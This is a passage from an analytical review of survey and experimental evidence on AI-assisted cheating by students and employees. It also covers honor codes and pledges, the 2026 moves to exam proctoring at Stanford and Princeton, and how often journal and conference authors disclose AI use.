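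Any claim that AI has increased cheating needs a comparison with earlier years, which Lee, Pope and their co-authors had. For years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, 60% to 70% of students in their high-school surveys reported at least one kind of cheating in the previous month, and the share hardly changed afterward. This is good evidence against a sudden wave of cheating in 2023, when the software was new and much weaker than it is now. It is less informative about how students cheated, because a student who switched from copying from a friend to copying from a chatbot would count once in both years.

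Since then, some use of AI has become normal. *Teachers worried about students cheating with AI* (DeJager, 2026) cites a College Board estimate that 84% of high-school students used generative AI for schoolwork in 2025. A blog post, *Research paper* (2026), discusses a spring 2026 survey at an unnamed university in which 84% of students used generative AI at least weekly. These figures include plenty of legitimate use, such as asking for an explanation of a difficult idea.

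Fewer surveys ask about misuse. The largest, by Igor Chirikov and colleagues, appeared in *Science* in May 2026 and covered more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities. Kapoor reports for the University of California that misuse rose with how often students used AI. In Britain, YouGov polled 1,027 students in mid-2025 about AI in graded work, according to Times Higher Education's *Quarter of students ‘believe AI-assisted work will go undetected’*. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 2,499 students, for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025).

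| What counted | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting graded work made entirely by AI, unedited | British students (Times Higher Education) | 3% |
| Generating a whole piece of graded work, then editing it | British students (Times Higher Education) | 8% |
| Putting any AI-made material in graded work | British students (Times Higher Education) | 15% |
| Using AI in an exam or assignment without indicating it | University students, by randomized response (Contractor and Reyes) | 16% |
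| Ever using AI against the institution's rules or guidance | Students in 47 countries (Gillespie and colleagues) | 59% |

The figures in the table range from 3% to 59% largely because the questions cover different behavior, though any of them could be reported as "cheating with AI". Some of the British students may have had permission to include AI-made material. The 16% figure covers concealment, while the 59% figure covers any rule-breaking, however minor, so it would include a student who once fixed their grammar with a chatbot in a course that banned it.

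### Employees

The most widely quoted workplace figures also come from Gillespie and colleagues. They surveyed people online between November 2024 and January 2025, using research panels matched to each country's adult population by age, gender and region. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG helped fund the work, which researchers at the University of Melbourne carried out independently.

Almost half of the employees who used AI at work admitted using it in ways that broke their employer's policies. About the same share had put sensitive company information or copyrighted material into public AI tools, and 57% had hidden their AI use, either by not mentioning it or by presenting AI-made content as their own.

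These percentages cover only those of the 32,352 employees surveyed who used AI at work, though people sometimes quote them as if half of all 48,340 respondents had broken a policy. They also count anyone who had ever done what the question described. Of the 47% who had used AI in ways that others could consider inappropriate, about a third said they had done so only rarely.

The figure for hiding AI use is also an uncertain measure of dishonesty. Only two in five employees said their employer had a policy on generative AI, so many of those who kept quiet may have had no duty to disclose. Pasting a chatbot's summary into an email without comment counts as presenting AI content as one's own, but it may not break any rule.

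More employees reported inappropriate use by others (63%) than by themselves (47%). This gap resembles the Chicago result but isn't directly comparable, because the question about others was whether employees had seen or heard of anyone doing it. If everyone in an office of twenty hears about one careless colleague, all twenty can truthfully say yes.

### Shame, unclear rules and who answers

Shame lowers self-reported rates of AI use and cheating, and its effect may depend on who is asking. *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026) asked 19 computing students to compare how comfortable they felt telling classmates, professors and teaching assistants about their AI use, but did not try to measure how strong the shame was. Nguyen and Goto surveyed students through schools that remind them every semester that cheating can lead to expulsion, which may help explain why so few admitted it directly.

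Unclear rules cause a different error, because people cannot report a breach they do not recognize. Suppose 40% of a class has broken a rule on AI and a quarter of those students do not realize it. Even if everyone answers honestly, a survey will give a figure of 30%. A list experiment will give the same result, because its anonymity only protects students who know they broke the rule. Nguyen and Goto's estimate is therefore the share of students who thought they had cheated.

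Confusion about AI rules is common. At Middlebury, 19.0% of students found their courses' AI rules unclear, and only 31.4% knew how to cite AI properly. Among the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 56% had used AI at work without knowing whether they were allowed to. A lecturer commenting on Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* wrote that most of the misuse they saw was in assignments that permitted AI, and doubted that the students thought they were cheating. Students can also report permitted AI use as cheating because they feel guilty about it.

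People who answer a survey may also differ from those who ignore it. At Middlebury, 739 of 2,760 students started the survey and 634 got as far as the questions on AI use. Contractor and Reyes weighted the answers so that each major counted in proportion to its size, but this cannot correct for students who stayed away because of their AI use. Without any assumptions about the students who did not answer, the 82.7% figure shows only that between 19% and 96% of the whole college used AI. The true figure is almost certainly near the top of that range. A separate survey by the student newspaper, which asked a different question, found 85.2% among 1,026 respondents, but it also relied on volunteers.

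Interviews make this problem worse. In the pilot study *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025), only one of the 15 students invited to an interview accepted. Paid online panels have a different weakness, since people who regularly fill in online surveys may use AI more than other people do.

### Lower bounds, trends and base rates

The best check on a survey is a record of what each respondent actually did. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of how far people misreport sensitive matters, concentrates on studies that have such a record. Researchers rarely have one for AI use, though for published papers they can compare what authors say about their use with estimates based on the text. Some researchers have analyzed chatbot logs, and Contractor and Reyes note that the tasks in them resemble the ones students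 report, which suggests that students describe their kinds of use fairly accurately. But the logs do not show whether a teacher had allowed the use.

Without such records, admissions are most useful as a minimum estimate of rule-breaking, because people seldom confess to breaking a rule they have kept. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found that 22.5% of survey respondents who reviewed for ICML under a ban on language models admitted using one. The true share among respondents was probably at least about that high, but the share among all reviewers under the ban could be lower, because those who ignored the survey may have followed the rule more often.

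Repeated surveys can show trends if the questions and recruitment method stay the same. *Students Think AI Hurts Their Thinking. They Use It Anyway* (2026) describes a December 2025 survey by the research organization RAND, in which 62% of more than 1,200 students used AI for homework help, up from 48% a few months earlier. A rise that large is probably mostly real, but reported use also rises when people become less embarrassed to admit it. If 90% of students use AI throughout and the share of users willing to admit it grows from two-thirds to four-fifths, reported use climbs from 60% to 72%. Imas expects the shame to fade within a few years, which would strengthen this effect.

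Comparisons between groups raise the same difficulty. At Middlebury, 89.0% of men reported using AI, compared with 78.6% of women, as did 87.4% of natural science majors, compared with 53.8% of literature majors. Literature students may have less use for the software, or admitting to using it may be more embarrassing in their departments, and the survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

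Surveys are also a poor guide to the share of submitted work that is AI-written, which a detector's users need to know. In the British poll, 11% of students said they had at some point used AI to generate a whole piece of graded work, with or without editing it. If each of them did so for one assignment in five, only about 2% of submitted work would be AI-written.

People's predictions about their own behavior can't show what a rule would do either. At Middlebury, 52.5% of students said they would be likely to use AI if it were unrestricted, 40.9% if they had to cite it and 13.3% if it were banned. The last figure is probably too low, because students who said they would use AI under a ban were admitting they would cheat. Among employees, by contrast, Gillespie and colleagues found that breaches such as uploading company data were most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%)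 and least common where there was no policy (33%). They suggest that bans may not work, but employers may have introduced bans because staff were already misusing AI, and employees who know about a ban can more easily tell when they have broken it.

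## Honor codes and pledges

Much of the evidence for honor codes also comes from surveys of admitted cheating. Princeton and Stanford have two of the best-known codes, and their students long took exams with no teacher watching, but in 2026 both universities decided to let teachers watch.

### The parts of a traditional code

In 1876 an editorial in Princeton's student newspaper called supervised exams "a means of bad moral education". The writer thought students would become dishonest if the college treated them as dishonest, and honorable if it treated them as honorable, according to a passage from The Atlantic in NextDraft's *Proctors’ Gamble* (2026). The writer wanted a signed pledge on every paper instead. Princeton adopted an honor code in 1893.

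Traditional honor codes usually have four parts: students sign a pledge, teachers do not supervise exams, students must report classmates they suspect of cheating, and a committee of students investigates and judges the cases. Princeton's system had all four until 2026, and its pledge begins "I pledge my honor that I have not violated the Honor Code". According to *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (Jarrett and Gordin, 2026), the proposal that Princeton's faculty later approved, the student committee handles only in-class exams. Suspected cheating on papers, problem sets and take-home exams goes to a joint committee of faculty and students.

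Some honor codes cover more than academic work. Students at the University of Virginia pledge not to lie, cheat or steal, and until recently expulsion was the only punishment their honor committee could impose. WHYY's *Princeton ends century-old tradition of unsupervised exams amid AI concerns* recounts that a student was expelled in 1971 for taking cans of Coke from a vending machine that someone had left open. Since 2023, Virginia students who admit guilt have been able to take two semesters' leave or propose their own way of making amends.

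Each part of an honor code affects honesty differently. The pledge makes cheating more uncomfortable because anyone who cheats has also lied. Leaving students unsupervised is the moral education that the 1876 editorial had in mind, on the theory that people live up to trust. The duty to report creates some chance of being caught even with no teacher in the room. Student judges have a less direct effect, in that students may accept the rules more readily and report breaches more willingly if their peers decide the cases.

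A traditional honor code relies on trust less than it appears to, because students are expected to report each other's cheating. Brian Conrad, a mathematician who worked on reforming Stanford's code, said in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to begin exam proctoring following pilot program* (2026) that the whole system rested on the idea that "students would rat each other out". Princeton did not rely on the pledge alone either. Its old rules required a proctor when a student had to take an exam away from their classmates, because nobody else would be there to report a breach.

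### Colleges with and without codes

For *Academic Dishonesty* (1993), Donald McCabe and Linda Treviño surveyed 6,096 students at 31 selective American colleges, 14 with honor codes and 17 without. Students at the colleges with codes admitted to less cheating. McCabe found the same pattern in surveys from 1990, 1995 and 1999, which together covered more than 12,000 students on 48 campuses. Serious cheating on tests was typically a third to a half lower at colleges with codes, and serious cheating on written work was a quarter to a third lower.

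Those are big differences, but they don't show that the codes caused them. Honor codes are most common at small, residential colleges, where students know one another and their teachers, and cheating might be rarer there anyway. Applicants who care about honor may prefer a college with a code. The causation can also run the other way, since a code is easier to maintain where students are already honest. At Middlebury College, the student newspaper called for the end of the honor code after two-thirds of students admitted in a survey to breaking it, according to Inside Higher Ed. If colleges like that drop their codes, the remaining codes will look more effective than codes are in general.

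People who have signed a promise may also be more reluctant to admit in a survey that they broke it. Suppose that 45% of students cheat at colleges with and without honor codes, that everyone answers truthfully where there is no code, and that a third of the cheaters at colleges with codes deny it. Surveys would then show cheating rates of 45% without a code and 30% with one, even though the codes had changed only what students told researchers.

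McCabe and Treviño's more detailed results also suggest that a college's culture matters more than the code itself. In the 1993 study, students' own cheating was most closely related to how much cheating they saw among their peers. Students also cheated less if they thought their peers would report them. There were exceptions to the main pattern, including a college without a code where cheating was rare. A code may help create a culture in which students expect honesty from each other, but a college can apparently have either one without the other.

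A better test would follow one college as it adopted or dropped an honor code. Princeton now offers something close to this, but the comparison will be hard to interpret because the software students might use to cheat is changing at the same time.

### Experiments with pledges

Researchers can rule out differences between colleges as an explanation by choosing at random who signs a pledge. Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely did this in *The Dishonesty of Honest People* (2008). They gave students a few minutes to find pairs of numbers that added up to 10 in a series of grids, and offered money for each grid solved. Some students handed in their work, while others kept it and reported their own scores, so they could lie. In one experiment, some of the students who could lie first signed a statement that the study fell under their university's honor system. Their universities had no honor code,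 but a reminder about honesty seemed to be enough, as they reported scores close to those of students who could not cheat.

In a better-known experiment from the same article, 229 people first wrote down either the Ten Commandments or ten books they had read in high school. Among those who could lie, the books group claimed to have solved 4.22 grids on average and the Commandments group 2.77. People who could not lie solved about 3.1 whichever list they had written. Ariely later said, in a passage on the website Farnam Street, that reminders of honor codes gave the same result as the Commandments, with no cheating.

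Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues repeated the Commandments experiment in 25 laboratories with 5,786 people, following a plan the original researchers had approved (*Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, 2018). In the main analysis, which used 19 of the laboratories, people who could lie claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the Commandments than after recalling books. The confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out anything like the original drop of 1.45. The laboratories did not repeat the honor-code experiment, so that result may still be right. But it depends on the same idea, that reminding people of moral standards stops them from cheating, which now has much less support.

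Another influential finding has been discredited. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported that people were more honest if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence included data from a car insurer, in which customers who signed first reported driving about 10% more miles, an answer that could raise their premiums. In 2020 the original researchers and two colleagues published six new studies that found no benefit from signing first. The next year, the research blog Data Colada showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the article. Some institutions may still put the pledge at the top of a form because of this study, but it doesn't support the practice.

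Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues compared pledges with threats in *Deterring Cheating in Online Environments* (2015). They studied 632 students taking online exams in India and 2,378 people doing a task on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. They measured cheating directly instead of relying on self-reports. An honor code reduced cheating only slightly, by an amount that could have been chance. A stern warning that spelled out the consequences of cheating cut it roughly in half in both settings. The experiment is among the more relevant to AI-assisted work because nobody watched the participants, much as nobody watches a student write an essay at home.

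Tobias Cagala, Ulrich Glogowsky and Johannes Rincke found that an honesty pledge could increase cheating. For *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams* (2024), they randomly chose some students at a German university to sign a declaration of honesty before a written exam. They measured copying by comparing the answers of students who sat next to each other with the answers of students who sat apart. Any two students in a course will share some mistakes because they had the same teacher and textbook, but if neighbors share more mistakes than other pairs do, some of them have probably copied. The method estimates how much a group copied without identifying who copied.

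In an experiment by Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke, copying roughly doubled among students who signed a declaration promising honesty, while close supervision eliminated it in another group. They suggest that the declaration weakened the norm against cheating, perhaps because students inferred from the request that many others were dishonest. Parents in Haifa may also have read an unintended message into the fine for lateness. This was only one experiment, at a university where students were not used to signing pledges. A pledge may seem less suspicious at a college where everybody has signed one for a century.

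The largest test is *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2025), by Janis Zickfeld and colleagues. They had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which players reported income, paid tax on it and could keep more money by lying. The researchers randomly gave each player one of 21 oaths or none. Ten of the oaths significantly increased the tax people paid, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The other 11 made no clear difference. Neither experts nor ordinary people could pick out the most effective oaths in advance.

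These experiments suggest that a well-worded promise can reduce cheating somewhat, and that many promises do nothing. A dean who drafts a pledge is unlikely to know whether it will work without testing it. None of the experiments tested a whole honor code (with its duty to report and its student judges), followed people who had lived under one for years, or involved AI-assisted writing. Players in the tax game also made their choice minutes after the oath and knew exactly what counted as lying. A student with a three-week essay and a vague rule about AI has more time to forget the promise and more ways to excuse breaking it.

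### Why Stanford and Princeton brought in supervision

At Stanford, the duty to report cheating had stopped working years before ChatGPT. Students reported two of the 136 honor code violations the university recorded in 2018–19 and none of the 393 it recorded in 2020–21, according to The Stanford Daily. Jennifer Schwartz Poehlmann, a chemistry lecturer, told the paper that upset students had come to her after exams to say they had seen someone cheat. In a large class, they often did not know the person's name or did not want to be a witness, so she could do nothing.

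In 2023 Stanford ended the duty to report and lifted its ban on proctoring, though only for a trial. The trial grew from a handful of courses in spring 2024 to 28 a year later, according to Stanford University's *Faculty Senate hears report on proctoring pilot, academic integrity issues* (2025). The *Winter 2025 AIWG Progress Update* (2025), from the working group that ran the trial, reports that its courses had more than 2,000 enrollments by early 2025 and that an outside consultant collected feedback from students and staff.

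Instructors reported that supervision helped them judge what students had learned, made the standards clearer and reduced students' frustration. One student said it felt more like a level playing field. In Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes to allow proctoring, amend Open Access Policy* (2026), Poehlmann, who co-chaired the working group, said the old expectations had put "an unsustainable moral burden" on students, who had to choose between cheating to keep up and reporting their peers. The Stanford Daily's *UGS passes bill to allow proctored exams* (2026) reported that the undergraduate senate had passed a bill in favor of the change. The Faculty Senate then voted unanimously for the change on April 23, 2026. Since September 1, instructors have been allowed but not required to supervise any in-person exam.

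The published findings are mostly about how people felt. Faculty volunteered their courses, so participants may have favored supervision more than their colleagues did. In 2025 Poehlmann told the Faculty Senate that reliable statistics on cheating were hard to get because students had so rarely reported any, and that the group was analyzing surveys taken before and after exams. The trial is decent evidence that supervision is practical and that students can tolerate it, but much weaker evidence of how much cheating it prevented.

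*After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams* (Bonette, 2026) reports that Princeton's faculty voted on May 11, 2026, with one person opposed, to supervise all in-class exams from July 1. Jarrett and Gordin describe growing numbers of requests from students and faculty who believed that cheating had become widespread. A student can now get answers from a chatbot on a small device, which takes less effort than older methods and is harder for classmates to notice. Students also feared that others would shame them or publish their personal details online if they reported someone openly, so many reports were anonymous, and the student committee struggled to follow them up. Meanwhile, teachers had replaced many take-home exams with in-class ones, partly because of AI, so cheating during in-class exams mattered more.

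The change is smaller than some headlines suggested. The ban on supervision was a rule the faculty had imposed on itself, not part of the student committee's constitution. Students still sign the pledge and must still report violations, and the committee still judges the cases. Proctors watch, write down what they see and testify if the committee asks, but they don't interfere during the exam. The deans expect this to protect innocent students as well as catch guilty ones, since the committee will have another witness.

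The student newspaper's surveys of graduating seniors show that the duty to report had achieved little. The 2025 survey had 501 respondents. An Inside Higher Ed article reposted by AACRAO, an association of college registrars, gives some of its results, and Princeton Alumni Weekly's *What’s Foul and Fair When Students Use AI?* gives that year's figures on banned AI use. The 2026 results are in The Daily Princetonian's *Academics* (2026).

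| Share of Princeton seniors who | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had cheated | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Knew of a breach and did not report it | 44.6% | 46.8% |
| Had reported someone | 0.4% | under 1% |
| Used AI when it was banned (arts and sciences degrees) | 25% | 27% |
| Used AI when it was banned (engineering degrees) | 37% | 46% |

In 2026, 27% of Princeton seniors said they had used banned AI, by the lower of two figures, while 24.8% said they had cheated. Unless different people answered the two questions, some students who used AI against the rules did not think of it as cheating under the Honor Code. They may have been right, since Princeton's student committee has no authority over work done at home. Either way, a pledge that mentions only the Honor Code will not remind these students of their AI use.

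Students were reluctant to report cheating before AI and social media, so these cannot be the whole explanation for their silence. In a 1996 poll of 2,002 Princeton students, 60% said they would not report a close friend they saw cheating in an exam, although about 62% would report someone they did not know well. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Commitment to Honor Code Tenets Shaky* (1996) adds that about 92% would not report anyone on suspicion alone. But only about 7% said they had seen cheating and kept quiet, and only 2% admitted to cheating. The 2025 figures are far higher, but they come from seniors looking back on their whole time at Princeton and cover more than exams. Cheating has probably become more common, though by how much is unclear.

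More recently, The Daily Princetonian's *AI-related Honor Code cases climb in latest five-year report* (2026) described a rise in cases involving AI. The number of cases is a poor measure of cheating at the university because it depends on people's willingness to report, and few people there were willing.

### What the defenders of the old system said

In a student government survey of 806 Princeton students, 50.1% favored supervised exams and 44.9% opposed them, according to Bonette. Opponents said that students should behave honorably and that the 1893 agreement obliged students and faculty to trust each other. Some students who did not support the new policy had practical concerns, such as whether departments would enforce it consistently.

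At Oberlin College, which also decided to let professors supervise exams, student Charlie McLaughlin wrote that the change was "a clear sign that this school doesn't trust us". Fortune (2026) reports that he conceded students might not deserve that trust, which he found even sadder. *Can honor survive the 21st century?* (2026), a guest essay in The Daily Princetonian, similarly treated the main issue as the kind of community students are willing to live in. Dartmouth's *Exams and Proctoring* describes a related argument, that a student who behaves well under supervision is only complying and loses a chance to practice honor.

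That argument can hold even if supervision reduces cheating, because a college might accept some extra cheating in order to teach integrity. But it does depend on students learning integrity from being trusted, and the evidence for this is weak. The best support is the lower rate of admitted cheating at colleges with codes, which has several other explanations. The trust also hurts honest students, who lose out to classmates who cheat. Many of the requests for supervision at Princeton came from students.

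When Stanford first considered supervising exams, students largely opposed it. They feared a more hostile campus and thought unconscious bias might lead proctors to watch Black and brown students more closely. In response, the working group covered bias in its proctor training, but it has not published figures showing whether the training works. Opinion shifted during the trial, and a physics professor told the Faculty Senate in 2026 that students now arrived at exams expecting supervision.

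Holly Tatum, a psychologist at Randolph College in Virginia, told Inside Higher Ed that many students there choose to take tests in a supervised room so that nobody can accuse them of cheating. Tricia Bertram Gallant, who directs the academic integrity office at the University of California, San Diego, thought it unfair to expect students to resist tempting software and monitor their classmates during their own exams. She also warned that a teacher can watch 30 students closely but would find it hard even to check the identities of 600. Not every college has followed Princeton. A proposal to supervise exams across Middlebury failed in December 2025.

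### Writing at home, where nobody is watching

A proctor can't supervise an essay that a student writes at home over several weeks, and classmates usually can't see how the student wrote it. A roommate or close friend might, but students are least willing to report their roommates and close friends. Of the four parts of a traditional code, only the pledge works much as it did before. Student judges can still hear cases, but somebody has to bring them evidence. Princeton's old rule required a proctor for students who took exams away from their classmates, and by the same reasoning every essay written at home would need one.

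In McCabe's surveys, the gap in cheating between colleges with honor codes and those without was smaller for written work than for tests. The difference is modest and may have other causes, but it is what one would expect if the presence of classmates in the exam room explained part of the codes' effect.

Rules still seem to restrain people when nobody can check. In the 2026 Princeton survey, more than 80% of arts and sciences seniors used AI when teachers allowed it, compared with 27% when teachers banned it. Among engineering seniors, the share fell from more than 90% to 46%. Some of the drop may come from students' reluctance to admit breaking a rule, and students may have had fewer assignments where AI was banned. But if even half of the drop is real, many students followed a rule they could easily have broken. The figures can't show whether the Honor Code contributed, since students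 without a code might respond to a ban in the same way.

Reported violations have risen under the honor code at Williams College in Massachusetts. The Williams Record, the student newspaper, found that the college's academic integrity committee received reports of 55 violations in the fall of 2025 alone, compared with 25 in each of the two previous academic years, and that banned AI use was the main reason. The increase could reflect teachers looking harder for AI as well as students using it more.

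If a pledge is the only safeguard left, its wording matters more. A student who promises to follow the honor code has to know what the code bans, and Stanford's working group found that students wanted clearer guidance on what each course allows, especially for AI. A pledge could instead name the act, for example by having the student state that no chatbot drafted any part of the essay. That would make it harder to use AI for half the essay and still feel honest. The tax experiment showed that an oath's content can determine whether it has any effect, but whether this wording would help is a guess. A specific pledge also becomes awkward when the rule is more complicated than a ban, because the student then has to say which uses took place, which turns the pledge into a disclosure form.

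Many teachers have instead decided to have students do the work in person. Stanford University now advises instructors to hold important assessments in person where possible, and strongly discourages remote supervision, whether by software or by a person watching online. At Caltech, in-person exams have been one response to concerns about outside help, according to The California Tech's *Seeking Student Perspectives on the Honor Code and In-Person Exams* (2026). Some Princeton alumni, in letters responding to Bonette's article, suggested open-book or open-internet exams so that students would have less to hide.

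Supervised exams work better for some subjects than others. A two-hour exam can show whether a student understands organic chemistry, but not readily whether they can spend a month with an archive and work out what it means. Conrad told The Stanford Daily that it was very unfortunate that grades would probably have to depend far more on timed tests. Researchers and lawyers mostly can't move their work into a supervised room. Co-authors are a partial exception to the lack of witnesses because they may see one another's drafts, but they also share credit for the paper and would share the damage from exposing it.

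## What happens when journals and conferences require disclosure

Journals and conferences can't supervise the writing, so they mostly depend on authors to report their own AI use. Many have required disclosure since 2023. Several groups have measured the share of papers that contain one, and their figures range from 0.1% to 64%.

### The standard rule

Most publishers have similar rules. An AI system can't be an author, and the human authors must disclose how they used AI and are responsible for everything in the paper, including the AI's mistakes. The ban on AI authors follows from ICMJE's conditions for authorship, because software can't agree to be accountable for the work. *AI and authorship* describes a demanding version of the disclosure requirement, in which authors give the tool's name, version and maker, when they used it and what they used it for.

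*Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found that 97 of 100 journals barred AI authors, 96 required disclosure and 93 allowed AI-assisted writing. They agreed less about AI-made images, which 37 allowed and 39 prohibited. Rules are less common in computer science. According to *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, 35 of 65 leading conferences had a disclosure policy, and 29 of those 35 borrowed closely from the policies of four professional societies. One society, the Association for Computing Machinery, tells authors to disclose when they are unsure. None of the four gives specific guidance on what details a disclosure must contain.

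Publishers are still tightening these rules. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer plans to require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026. PLOS Medicine (2026) announced updated policies in December.

### Many signs of AI, few disclosures

Yongyuan He and Yi Bu of Peking University conducted the largest study of whether such rules work, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025; published in PNAS in 2026). They sorted 5,114 leading journals by their AI rules as of January 2025 and found that 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy they could identify. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

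He and Bu then estimated how much AI-written text these journals published, using the abstracts of 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. Their method works because chatbots favor certain words. Suppose an adjective appears in 1% of abstracts by people and 11% of abstracts by AI. If it appears in 3% of one month's abstracts, AI probably wrote about 20% of them, because 0.2 × 11% + 0.8 × 1% = 3%. He and Bu used all the adjectives together and chose the share that best fitted the observed frequencies. The result describes a group of papers and can't show whether AI wrote any particular one.

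They checked the trend with three other methods. Counting 110 words typical of AI text gave nearly the same result, as did comparing word frequencies with those from before ChatGPT. Results from ZeroGPT, an AI text detector, matched less closely, on a much smaller sample of 30 abstracts a month.

To count disclosures, He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 for mentions of AI tools. A language model then judged whether each passage reported using AI for writing rather than in an experiment. Only 76 papers, or about 0.1%, disclosed such use. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated share of AI text was about 40 times the disclosure rate, which implies that roughly 17% of papers showed signs of AI.

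Other estimates of AI use are similar. Liang and colleagues (2025), who developed the word-frequency method, put the share at up to 22% in computer science and up to 9% in mathematics. NTU's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (2026) reports that a detector classed at least one passage as AI-written in 12.4% of the biomedical papers from 2025 that a researcher there analyzed. Replacing 17% with 9% or 12.4% would still leave more than 20 papers with signs of AI for each one that disclosed its use.

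The count of 76 is probably too low, because He and Bu searched only the methods and acknowledgments sections. Most journals tell authors to put disclosures there, but a few collect them in a cover letter or on the submission form, where readers never see them. Papers also take months to publish, so many of those from 2023 must have been finished before their journals had a rule.

He and Bu's best-known result is that AI text grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Times Higher Education reported this as similar disclosure rates in the two groups, but He and Bu compared the growth of AI text. A rule that allows AI and asks authors to mention it gives them little reason to use less of it, so similar growth doesn't show that they ignored the rule. The comparison is also imprecise because He and Bu did not know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal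 that introduced one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along.

The few papers that did disclose are more relevant to whether the policies work. Two-thirds of them appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all the journals had one. If journals with a policy also published about 70% of the papers, the policies made no visible difference to disclosure either. But with only 76 papers, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

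### Asking on the submission form

In April 2024, the medical publisher BMJ Group began requiring everyone who submits a paper to say whether they used AI. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) examined 25,114 manuscripts that 49 BMJ Group journals received between then and November. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7%. Of those who disclosed, 87% had used AI to improve their writing, 7.5% to translate and 1% to write code.

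AlFayyad and colleagues compare the 5.7% with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI, and suggest that authors may be underreporting. In a preprint of the study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, they wrote that compulsory questions "may have only limited value". But researchers who use AI don't necessarily use it for every paper, so the figures could differ even if everyone were honest.

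Large author teams have the opposite effect. The BMJ manuscripts had nearly nine authors on average. If each of nine authors had an independent 10% chance of using AI on a paper, about 61% of papers would involve some AI use. The author who fills in the disclosure form may not know whether the other eight used AI.

The JAMA Network, another group of medical journals, began asking a similar question in 2023. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, found that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 of the network's journals. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. Half of those who declared AI use had used it for language and editing.

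Cancer journals provide a rough idea of how much AI use these forms miss. In *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*, Evanko and Di Natale ran a detector on manuscripts submitted to ten journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR). In 2024 it flagged 23% of the abstracts but only 10% of the methods sections, so whether a paper is flagged can depend on which part the detector reads. The detector flagged 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT, so false positives explain very little of the 23%. The 2024 rate for abstracts is about four times the rate at which BMJ's authors disclosed AI use that year, though the journals may attract different authors.

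Evanko and Di Natale also found that detections of AI text in reviewers' comments fell in the quarter after the AACR journals banned reviewers from using AI, then began to climb again.

A detector misses many people who disclose their AI use. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a detector on 7,251 articles that JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. It was meant to flag articles in which AI had written more than a tenth of the text. It flagged 195, and only six of those acknowledged using a language model for the writing. Across all 7,251 articles, 15 acknowledged such use, so the detector caught 40% of the articles that disclosed it. The other nine may have used AI too lightly to reach the threshold, or the detector may have failed. The 40% is a very rough figure because it rests on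 so few papers, but it suggests that more than 195 of the articles were written with AI help.

Two studies counted disclosures at JAMA Network Open in different ways. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use on the form for 4.1% of manuscripts submitted there, while Wolfrath and colleagues found an acknowledgment in 0.2% of its published articles. Part of this twentyfold gap exists because the published articles include a year's worth from before ChatGPT could have helped with them. The form also covered uses such as data analysis, which Wolfrath and colleagues left out. These differences probably don't explain the whole gap, and some authors apparently tell editors about AI use that readers never learn about.

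### Conference papers

Disclosure is far more common at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to look for statements about AI use in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a large conference on language technology. They found such statements in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers.

Among papers with a disclosure statement, 96.5% at ICLR and 81.4% at EMNLP mentioned editing the text, while 16.1% and 23.3% mentioned code. Only about 2% at either conference mentioned AI-generated data, which computer scientists surveyed by Mohapatra and Pruthi thought much more important to disclose. That may be because few authors used AI to generate data. Authors may also find it easier to admit using AI for grammar than for the research itself.

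The same statement appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions. It says that a language model improved the grammar and flow, that it had no part in the ideas or experiments, and that the authors take full responsibility. Mohapatra and Pruthi found that the papers shared no authors. A detector classed the statement as AI-written, so perhaps many authors asked a chatbot for a disclosure and got the same answer, or copied one from a shared source. The statement may be true of some of the papers, but readers can't learn much about any of them from it.

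Many other statements were also thin. Authors took responsibility for the work in only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements, whereas 71% of the surveyed researchers expected this. About half of the ICLR statements listed things the authors had *not* used AI for. Counting statements therefore shows much more about whether authors complied with the form of the rule than about whether they were candid.

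*AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (Plagiarism Today, 2025) reports that a detector rated 61% of ICLR 2026 submissions as mostly or entirely human-written and only 9% as more than half AI text. So more papers disclosed AI use than showed heavy signs of it, the opposite of the pattern in journals. But the heavy users weren't necessarily honest, because 36% of papers carried no statement and all of the 9% could in principle be among them.

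### Why the rate runs from 0.1% to 64%

The studies counted disclosures in different places and years, and in different fields.

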